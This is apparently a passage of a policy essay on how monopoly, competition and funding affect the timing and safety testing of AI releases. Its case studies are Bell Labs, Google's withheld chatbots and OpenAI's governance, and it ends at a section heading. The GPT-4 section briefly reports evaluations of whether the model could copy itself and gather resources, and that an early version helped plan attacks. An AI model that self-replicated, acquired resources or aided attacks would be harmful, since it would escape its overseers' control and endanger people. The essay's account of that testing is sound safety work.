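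Testing an AI model before release is more like replacing that rail than maintaining a reactor, because the developer gives up sales for certain to prevent an accident that may never happen. After release, the developer is more like the reactor's owner, because a serious fault could force it to withdraw the model and lose the income. A single developer that depended on sales would therefore have a stronger financial reason to monitor its released models and repair them quickly than to spend longer testing new ones. A regulator could change this by blocking release until the tests were complete, since money spent on finishing them properly would then bring the first sale closer.

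*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* relies on a similar mechanism in its theoretical model, where safer AI earns its provider more. But its result comes from assumptions about customers, not from records of what developers did. No frontier AI developer has moved from competition to monopoly, so researchers can't make a comparison like Hausman's between reactors that changed owners and reactors that did not. They would also need to know how long each developer tested its models and what it spent on safety, which outsiders seldom learn.

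Counting AI incidents would not reliably show how safe a developer is. The OECD report quotes a warning from Rune Elvik, who reviewed 25 studies of transport deregulation, that a high number of reported incidents may be a sign that a company cares about safety. A careful AI developer could likewise report more faults than a careless one because it looked harder for them.

### Disasters too rare to appear in the data

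An accident at a nuclear plant can do far more damage than the owner would have to pay for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits owners' liability, and Congress has extended it seven times, according to AIER (2026), an American think tank that favours free markets. Suppose an accident would do $200 billion of damage but cost the owner $5 billion, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Safety work that halved that chance would be worth $10 million a year to society but only $250,000 a year to the owner. An owner that spent heavily to avoid shutdowns might still refuse to pay for that work.

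Hausman's data could not reveal such a refusal. If 50 reactors each ran for ten years at that level of risk, the expected number of disasters would be 0.05, or 0.1 if their new owners doubled the risk. Either way, a researcher would most likely see no disaster. Hausman acknowledges that she couldn't measure the risk of disaster directly and had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller faults. That may be reasonable for reactors, where a neglected pump can cause a brief shutdown or contribute to a meltdown.

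That presumption is less safe for AI, because a developer could make its model more reliable for customers without reducing the chance that the model would help someone make a weapon or act against its makers. Reducing everyday faults protects sales. Work on the more serious dangers mostly protects people who may never buy anything from the developer, and a monopoly would not give the developer any more reason to pay for it. A regulator that judged a single developer by its record of ordinary failures could therefore allow a release much too early.

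## Research paid for by a monopoly: Bell Labs and Google

AT&T and Google each spent years with plenty of money and no close rival, and both had important technology long before the public could use it. Their histories can help show how a company in that position decides when to release a product, which industry averages can't. AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, which dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century. Its operating companies ran local service, its Long Lines division carried long-distance calls, its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and from 1925 Bell Labs did the research.

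### How AT&T paid for Bell Labs

Bell Labs had 25,000 employees and a budget of $2 billion in 1982, according to *Effects of Deregulation and Divestiture on Research*, a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Western Electric paid 54% of the budget to have its products designed and another 3% for work on government contracts. The operating companies paid 11% for computer systems. AT&T paid the remaining 32%, which covered research and engineering of the whole network.

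Most of AT&T's share also came from the operating companies, through an agreement called the licence contract. AT&T charged each company up to 2.5% of its annual revenue for technical and administrative services, so a company with revenue of $4 billion could owe $100 million a year even if Bell Labs had invented nothing useful to it. The companies had little say in how AT&T spent the money and could not withdraw.

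Regulators set telephone rates to cover the companies' costs, and they usually accepted this fee as one of them. Callers therefore paid for the research, and OTA describes the fee as "essentially a 'tax' on telephone calls". State commissions occasionally refused to let a company charge its customers for part of the fee, so the income was not completely guaranteed. Western Electric's contribution was nearly as safe, since its main customers belonged to the same group. The Bell System still bought 92% of its equipment from Western Electric in 1982, according to figures cited in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022).

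AT&T's revenue was very secure, since customers would keep paying their telephone bills even if a physicist at Bell Labs needed five more years. Research with no specific short-term benefit was also cheap for a company of AT&T's size. It took only about a tenth of the Bell Labs budget, or $200 million, which was 0.3% of AT&T's sales.

### What the money bought

Stable funding supported almost six decades of research into nearly every part of telecommunications, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). Few companies without such funding did similar research. Of 110 American firms doing information technology R&D in 1981, only seven did any basic research.

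Some of Bell Labs' research took a long time to reach AT&T's customers. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, but AT&T didn't open its first large electronic telephone exchange until 1965. A company that needed transistor sales to pay its physicists could not have waited 18 years. Other manufacturers, licensed by AT&T, were selling transistor radios by 1954. A radio can fail without much harm, though, while AT&T expected its network equipment to last 20 to 40 years and built it to very high standards.

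The law caused other delays. Bell Labs created the Unix operating system in 1969, but AT&T could not sell computers that ran it until the 1980s, because a legal settlement had confined the company to telephone service.

### Ninety years to replace the operators

In early telephone exchanges, operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 or replace its last manual exchange until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the change took so long.

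They found that the operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did. Operators also timed calls for billing, helped callers who were lost and handled emergencies. Automatic switching required new telephones, new directories, new accounting and sometimes new buildings. Callers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, which a dial with ten numbers couldn't transmit, so AT&T had to put letters on the dial. AT&T also had to teach the public to use the dial.

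The size of the local market explains much of the delay after 1919. A network of 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and one of 45,000 has more than a billion. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a city grew, and automatic switching saved the most in the largest cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500.

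AT&T spent part of the delay testing automatic equipment. Trials in the early 1900s showed no worthwhile savings and no better service than operators gave. AT&T tested the equipment almost continuously from 1907 and recommended it for large cities in 1917, once it could match operators for speed and accuracy. A cautious AI developer would behave in roughly the same way, although AT&T was checking cost and quality of service rather than danger.

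Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that monopoly caused the delay. Rate regulation rewarded spending on equipment, because AT&T could use that spending to justify higher charges, and a monopoly could spread the cost over more customers. They add that Britain and Australia took about as long. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither comparison shows what would have happened under competition. In the United States, the first companies to adopt Strowger's switch were a few small independents, which used it mainly in rural areas where they had trouble staffing a switchboard all night. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that the effect of competition is hard to determine without a comparable competitive market.

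### The answering machine and the mobile telephone

AT&T had a more obviously commercial reason to hold back magnetic recording. In the 1930s, Clarence Hickman of Bell Labs built an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T then ordered the Labs to stop researching the technology, according to an account in Communications of the ACM that draws on the historian Mark Clark, who found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* quotes Clark as writing that senior managers hid the "impressive technical successes" of their own scientists.

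AT&T feared that people would use the telephone less if they thought a machine might be recording them, as Smithsonian Magazine reports from Clark's research. The privacy concern was real, but AT&T also stood to lose income from calls. The 60 years in Gizmodo's title refers to how long Hickman's work stayed hidden. Americans waited much less time for the product. Other companies offered magnetic answering machines in the United States from 1953, though few people bought one before the 1980s.

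AT&T deserves less of the blame for the delay of the mobile telephone. Engineers at Bell Labs proposed the cellular system in 1947. It divides a city into small cells so that callers in different cells can use the same radio frequency without interfering. Commercial service did not begin until 1983, in Chicago. AT&T could not offer it without a large band of frequencies, which only the Federal Communications Commission could assign. The company asked for one in 1958, and the commission began setting frequencies aside in the early 1970s, after what the National Research Council calls years of resistance to the idea.

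So the regulator accounts for more than a decade of the delay. The cause of the delay before 1958 is less clear. AT&T was in no hurry, but it also lacked the electronic switches needed to pass a moving caller from one cell to the next. Japan's state telephone monopoly opened the world's first commercial cellular service in Tokyo in 1979, so a monopolist could introduce the technology promptly if its government let it.

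### What changed when AT&T lost its protection

A federal investigation in the 1930s found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was using only 4,225 of the inventions. In January 1956, the company settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license its existing patents to anyone free of charge, and later ones for a reasonable royalty. The settlement, known as the 1956 consent decree, also kept AT&T out of other industries.

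*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how other inventors used the 7,820 patents that became free by counting how often other companies' later patents cited them. It compared this with citations of similar patents that AT&T did not own. Citations rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 in total. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, old companies.

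None of the increase came in telecommunications equipment. An inventor could now use AT&T's patents to build a better telephone, but the operating companies would not connect it to their network. In other industries, AT&T had no customers to defend and no control over who sold what. The result suggests that a single AI developer could share its techniques and still slow progress in its own market if it controlled access to the customers. The increase also gives a rough estimate of the value of openness, which a project would lose if it kept its methods secret for safety.

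The government's next antitrust case led to the break-up of the Bell System on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept long-distance service, manufacturing and most of Bell Labs, while seven new regional companies took over local service and could buy equipment from anyone. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% as a result, or 1,065 patents a year, compared with similar technologies in which Bell had not been active. Patenting by Bell's successor companies fell by about 24%, but the number of their most important patents did not fall. This is better evidence that a monopoly can slow a whole field than a simulation is, though patents measure how much people invent, not how soon they sell their inventions.

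Many people had expected the break-up to damage Bell Labs, which lost its licence fees. Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found no major change in staff or funding by then, but was concerned about how stable the funding would be. The number of researchers at Bell Labs and its successors rose from about 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, then fell to 1,570 in 2001. The National Research Council concluded that the industry had moved from long-term to short-term work.

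Competition also changed who decided when a product was ready. Under the monopoly, Bell Labs shared authority over design with the rest of the company and kept some control over a product after it went into production. In 1983, as AT&T prepared for competition, it gave that authority to the executives who ran each line of business. According to OTA, the aim was to make development respond more to marketing and manufacturing.

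Once American businesses could choose their own office switchboards, AT&T's share of sales fell from 100% to 24% in eight years, partly because it charged more and was slow to bring out new models. Regulators caused some of the delay because they had to approve its products. An AI company facing similar losses might also move release decisions from its testers to its sales managers. A single developer would have less commercial reason to do so.

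### The chatbots Google did not release

Google paid for its AI research out of search advertising. In 2021, search and related advertising brought in about $149 billion, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of $76 billion. In August 2024, federal district judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. He found that Google handled about 89% of American searches in 2020, and that in 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to browser developers, phone makers and others, largely to be the default search engine. He also cited a 2020 internal Google study, which showed that the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse.

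Google's income was so secure that it could give away research. In June 2017, a team of mostly Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that learns which words in a passage bear on one another. Most large language models since then have used it. Google used the transformer in its existing business, and by October 2019 was using one to interpret search queries.

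Google was much slower to offer the public a chatbot. In January 2020, it described one called Meena but released no public demonstration, and said it still had to work on safety and bias. In May 2021, it showed a successor, LaMDA, at its developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had led work on the chatbot, pressed for a release, and that executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded their own chatbot company. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups try LaMDA on a few restricted tasks.

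OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within a month, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement for it included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

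That April, Bloomberg reported that some employees who had tested Bard had begged the company not to launch it. It also reported that members of Google's responsible AI team had written a risk evaluation saying Bard was not ready and could cause harm, and that the head of the team had overruled it. She replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns to senior managers, who decided together to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch. If Bloomberg's account is right, this was product pressure in the strict sense, because Google released Bard sooner than its own safety reviewers advised.

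Google did not need the money. Alphabet had about $114 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2022, and its search revenue had risen to about $162 billion for the year, although fourth-quarter search revenue was slightly lower than a year earlier. Its shareholders and legal form were the same as a year earlier. After a rival appeared, Google went from restricted trials to a public launch in less than four months. This is stronger evidence for the view that rivalry causes most of the haste than what executives say about their own motives, because the same company behaved differently before and after the rival appeared.

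Besides competing with Google, ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes, which Google had not known. OpenAI also took much of the embarrassment of going first. Google might therefore have released a chatbot sooner than it had planned even if OpenAI had then gone out of business. A single developer that kept all its chatbots in the laboratory would have no competitor to provide this evidence, so it might underestimate demand for a long time and then face a great deal of it at once.

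### Did caution serve safety or profit?

People at Google have given several reasons for the delay. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told employees in December 2022 that Google was moving more conservatively than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in 2025 that the chatbot had not yet been good enough for people to accept it from Google. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said later that year that Google had invested too little in the transformer and had been scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things.

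These accounts mix concern for users with concern for the company. A chatbot that gives false medical advice harms the person who follows it, and it also harms the reputation of a search engine that people use to check facts. When a fault would harm both users and the company, self-interest can be enough to make a profitable monopolist careful. That incentive is missing when a fault would hurt people without embarrassing the company, and no public evidence shows how Google treated such faults before 2022.

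Google also had profits to protect. It earns money when people click on advertisements beside its search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives them less reason to click. This replacement effect would have discouraged a release even if the chatbot had been perfectly safe. None of the three men gave it as a reason, but executives facing an antitrust case had little reason to mention it in public. Safety seems not to have been the only obstacle, because Google changed course quickly in early 2023 and is unlikely to have fixed in a few months faults that it had been studying for years. It did keep some precautions, such as a waiting list for Bard and a label calling it an experiment.

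AT&T's reasons were just as varied. It tested automatic switches until they worked as well as operators did, which served its customers. It dropped magnetic recording largely to protect its income from calls. Neither decision concerned the kind of harm that worries people who want to delay frontier AI. The two companies are therefore good evidence that a company with secure revenue can be patient, but weak evidence that it will use the time to look for dangers. Their pace depended on how secure their revenue was, since both needed revenue throughout. Both were still very profitable when they began to hurry, AT&T when its markets opened and Google when a chatbot seemed to threaten search.

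### Would a joint project have such an income?

A new joint project would have no established business, such as telephone service or search advertising, to pay for its research. Frontier AI also costs far more relative to revenue than Bell Labs did. The whole of Bell Labs cost about 3% of AT&T's sales, while Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for future models was about 60% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A fee of 2.5% on that revenue, like the one AT&T charged its operating companies, would have raised about $400 million.

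The project could inherit the customers of the companies it replaced, and a regulator could steady its income by setting its prices, as American states set telephone rates. If the regulator counted testing as a legitimate cost and allowed a return on the equipment, a longer test could be profitable. For example, if the project bought $10 billion of computers for safety testing and the regulator allowed an 8% return, it would earn $800 million a year from them, as long as customers were willing to pay prices that high. Many of them could go back to older models or do without, whereas telephone customers had no other way to make a call.

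Governments could also hire a company that already had a secure income. Under Forethought's plan, private companies would do the development work. If Google were one of them, it could pay its staff from search profits during a long delay. But it would also have a reason to hold back products that compete with search, and its shareholders would be alarmed when something else threatened search. A new project would be less likely to delay a safe and useful model, because it would have no existing business to protect, but it would also have much less money to cover its costs while it tested a dangerous one.

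## What happened to OpenAI under nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and from 2019 a nonprofit board controlled a company with outside investors. It never had revenue from telephone service or search advertising to pay for its research. Until late 2022 it had few rivals, and in 2020 nobody else sold anything like its best language model. A joint project might start in a similar position, with a public mission, large expenses and little income of its own.

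### Donations that fell short

OpenAI was founded partly out of rivalry with Google. According to Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others met for dinner in July 2015 to discuss a new laboratory. Google had bought DeepMind, which looked likely to build AGI first, and they did not want Google alone to have it.

The founding donors pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only a fraction of it. Musk, who provided most of the early money, left the board in February 2018. Altman testified that Musk also pulled back his financial contributions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). By then computing cost tens of millions of dollars, and OpenAI was paying its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million a year. Altman and his colleagues decided that a nonprofit could not raise enough to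 compete with Google and Meta.

The first financial pressure on OpenAI came partly from its rivals. OpenAI was short of money, but a lab with no rivals to keep up with could have trained smaller models or saved longer for large ones.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise the billions of dollars it said it needed for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion (TechCrunch). Later investors negotiated lower limits. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple.

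The nonprofit's board had the legal authority to hold back a model it thought too dangerous to sell and let the investors lose money. Every investor signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own part of the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

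The cap did little to make investors patient. If the $10 million became $1 billion after ten years, the investor would have earned about 58% a year, compared with about 26% if it took twenty. An investor who expects to reach the cap can gain only by reaching it sooner. OpenAI did warn its investors that they might wait a long time. It said that it was working only on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had created safe AGI.

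In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but that this "would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The nonprofit's directors still had the final say, but OpenAI now depended on Microsoft for much of its money and all of its cloud computing.

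For years, OpenAI's tax filings did not reflect this change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the filings kept describing its work as free of any need to generate a financial return until the filing for 2024.

### Selling GPT-3 without a competitor

OpenAI changed its focus within a year. In June 2020 it began selling access to its language model GPT-3 through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive a reply.

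OpenAI (2020) said it had released a commercial product to secure enough funding and because it expected to learn how people would use and misuse powerful models. It chose to sell access rather than publish the model, partly for the money and partly because it could cut off anyone who used the model for spam or harassment. At first, it admitted only selected customers and reviewed each application before it could go live.

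Pressure from investors is a better explanation for this decision than fear of losing customers, because no competitor was selling a comparable model. Several former employees told Kahn that pressure to work on language models grew after Microsoft's first investment, partly because such models had immediate commercial uses. Sutskever accepted that the deal had created an expectation that OpenAI would make "some kind of a useful product". But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought the partnership had kept the company less commercial than it would otherwise have been, since Microsoft's thousands of salespeople meant OpenAI did not need to hire its own. In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

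Sales covered very little of OpenAI's spending. In 2022, according to internal documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million and expenses of about $545 million, or about $18 of spending for every dollar of revenue. A developer in that position needs products mainly to persuade investors that much larger sales will follow, so paying current bills isn't its reason to release a model early.

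In these years, the need for money seems to have changed what OpenAI worked on and led it to sell products after it had said it would not. It is harder to show that the need for money made any particular release come sooner, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI cut a safety test short to sell GPT-3.

### The people who left to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, left in December 2020 with a handful of colleagues. OpenAI (2020) said their new project, which became Anthropic, would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". Kahn counted about a dozen departures, many of them people who had worked on safety, and some former employees think OpenAI's shift toward commercial work was part of the reason.

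Amodei has since given a more personal explanation. According to The Decoder, he said he lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who made the important decisions about governance, safety studies and releases themselves. His account is consistent with a dispute about products, but also with one about who was in charge. Leaving did not free Anthropic's founders from commercial pressure. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance this pressure with safety, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

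### Rivals start to set the dates

By 2022 other companies had begun to release products like OpenAI's. OpenAI had limited access to DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, because it feared misuse. A former employee told Kahn that OpenAI reversed this decision as soon as Midjourney and Stability AI released competing programs. OpenAI says it opened access only after careful testing made it confident in its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since a rival's launch can influence when a company judges its safeguards to be good enough.

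ChatGPT is the clearer case. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and planned to release it early the next year, along with some chatbots. It had already built a chatbot on an older model, but set it aside because testers didn't know what to talk to it about. In mid-November, executives told staff to release the older chatbot within two weeks, and the staff did it in 13 days. A New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times reports that some executives feared rivals would bring out chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and also thought users' reactions would help them improve GPT-4.

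Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes account in which OpenAI revived the chatbot after its attempts at more specialised ones had failed, and as image programs such as Stable Diffusion were speeding up the whole field. So rivals were probably not the only reason, but they appear in both accounts.

ChatGPT was free when OpenAI released it, and each conversation cost the company a few cents, so OpenAI did not release it for the sales. But OpenAI was raising a large sum from investors at the time, and Kahn mentions the cynical view that this affected the release date. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence.

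Public demand didn't hurry the launch either, because nobody at OpenAI expected much demand. Willison quotes an account of a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but more than a million people used it within five days.

The same account says that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Helen Toner, a director at the time of the launch, said in 2024 that the board had no warning and learned of ChatGPT on Twitter (Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). No one has reported that a tester asked for more time, but the people most likely to ask had little chance to.

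Anthropic also had a chatbot but initially decided not to release it. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Toner praised that choice in a research paper that also criticised the race ChatGPT may have started, and the paper led to a dispute between her and Altman. Anthropic had no telephone monopoly supporting it and had reason to fear the same rivals as OpenAI, so competition did not force every developer to release quickly.

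### The months before GPT-4

OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out while taking its time with GPT-4, a much more capable model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes eight months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biology and nuclear risk tried to make the model do harm. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources, and concluded that it probably could not yet. An early version would help users plan attacks and find illegal goods for sale. OpenAI trained the launch version to refuse many such requests but acknowledged that risks remained.

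OpenAI used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to train GPT-4 to make fewer things up. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model on one internal test of factual accuracy. This supports OpenAI's argument that developers learn about safety by releasing models, although OpenAI learned here about ordinary mistakes rather than catastrophes.

OpenAI also worried that GPT-4 would make other companies hurry. It asked expert forecasters what would reduce that risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI did not wait. This is weaker evidence of product pressure than a tester's request for more time would be, because the forecasters were judging the effect on the industry and had not found a fault in the model. It does show that OpenAI had considered a longer delay and had a safety reason for one.

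OpenAI could afford eight months of safety work because Microsoft was paying. Microsoft had put in another $2 billion, unannounced, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. Its return depended on OpenAI's profits. Once the first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would take 75% of those profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it had earned $92 billion. OpenAI would have to make more than $17 billion in profit before Microsoft's share fell to 49%, and it was forecasting revenue of $200 million for 2023.

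### Who could bring OpenAI to a halt

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Sutskever and three who did not work for the company) dismissed Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No investor had a vote, and nobody showed that the directors had exceeded their powers. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

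The directors had authority over the company but could not make anyone supply what it needed to operate. Investors could refuse to put in more money, and Stokel-Walker describes huge pressure from them to bring Altman back. The crisis also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so staff could lose a lot of money if it dragged on.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to withdraw the computing power it provided to OpenAI, but it offered jobs to Altman and to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might accept. If they had, the board would have kept OpenAI's mission and models but had almost nobody to run them, while the staff continued their work at Microsoft, which owned the data centres. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so to try to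 keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

Rivalry made the employees' threat credible, because another company was ready to hire them all within days. A sole developer's staff could not continue frontier work elsewhere if the law forbade it. But they could still stop working, and a contractor that owned a joint project's data centres could refuse to run them. A board of governments would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors only if it owned the computers or had a contract that guaranteed their use.

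### Lost trust and safety

The law firm WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the directors. It had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. Although the crisis is often described as a fight over safety, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

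Toner's account is still partly about safety. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes several times, which made it impossible to know how well those processes worked (Fortune (2024)). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after she left, responded to her and her former colleague Tasha McCauley by citing WilmerHale's finding that no safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman (Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*).

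The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors may have had no complaint about any particular model but still doubted that they would hear about a dangerous one. A board that can't trust its information can't tell whether anyone is shortening the tests. But if WilmerHale is right, the directors weren't trying to delay a product, so the crisis shows who had power over OpenAI but provides little evidence of how directors would have used their power over a release date.

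In the months that followed, several safety researchers left. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control much more capable AI, said that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune (2024)). In June 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen argued to California's attorney general that the for-profit company now effectively controlled the nonprofit (Weissman (2024), in *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General*).

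The most direct evidence about testing comes from the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. An unnamed OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company had compressed its safety review, though OpenAI told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners on safety. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference and less than five months before closing a $6.6 billion funding round. Either event could have been the reason it hurried.

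### What witnesses said in Musk v. Altman

More details became public in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk claimed that the defendants had betrayed the nonprofit's mission for profit. The judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, but several witnesses testified about safety work.

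Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team that prepared for the risks of AGI, testified that OpenAI was very focused on research when she joined and became more focused on products over time. She also said Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. She did not think that model posed a great risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*).

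In this episode the pressure came through Microsoft, an investor that was trying to win search users from its rival Google. Forethought's joint project could have the same weakness. If it gave companies copies of its models to build into their products, a company in a hurry might release one before the project's reviewers had finished checking it.

The reports of Campbell's cross-examination differ. In one, she agreed that OpenAI probably needed a lot of money to build AGI. In the other, from Piedmont Exedra, she said a lot of computing power was needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She may have meant both. OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, and a nonprofit could work towards that without building the most powerful models itself, which takes far more money.

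McCauley, the former director, testified by video. She had joined the board in 2018, cautiously optimistic that the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors". By 2023, she said, the directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them, and doubts were growing about whether they were really overseeing the company. Altman disputed witnesses' claims that he was dishonest, and said he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

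Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, whom they were paying $1,500 an hour. They asked him to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. The jury never decided whether this had happened. When a lawyer for Microsoft asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, given that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, Schizer replied that it could have had more.

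Defending OpenAI, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). The company also argued that Musk had once supported a commercial structure (Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the three-year time limit (Fortune, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that he would appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

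### The restructuring of October 2025

By the time of the trial, OpenAI had replaced the capped-profit company. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. Critics of the plan wanted the nonprofit to keep control, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could each have blocked the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* asked whether OpenAI now owed its investors $26.6 billion, and what "control" would mean in practice.

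Under the agreement of October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, so it gave up ownership more than control, though Gioino describes it as having given up almost three-quarters of its control. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) explains that the power over directors comes from a special share, which the foundation would keep even if it sold the 26%.

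The change gave the foundation a new reason to care about sales. Under the old structure, it would receive large sums only after investors had reached their caps. Now, OpenAI says, the foundation shares proportionally with all other stockholders in any increase in the company's value. If its stake is worth $200 billion, a delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost it $10 billion. Bracy and Aguilar regard the special share as a risk that investors should know about. But that share could also reduce the pressure to release products quickly, because the foundation could sell its ordinary shares and keep its power over the board. It would then lose no money if a model came out late.

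A memorandum with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The directors of 2023 had no power this strong in writing about a particular model. But day to day, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, with advice from an internal group. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of a problem and then choose to overrule that decision.

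Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She thinks, though, that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. OpenAI has kept a few people off the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer but can't vote.

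The word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, and one critic, Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, told Gioino that this signals OpenAI is putting profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the wording had changed but the goal had not, and it still promises safe AGI elsewhere. A dropped word is poor evidence of how a company will handle its next model. Bracy and Aguilar reported in July 2026 that California's attorney general was still investigating OpenAI.

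### OpenAI's postponed listing and Anthropic's trust

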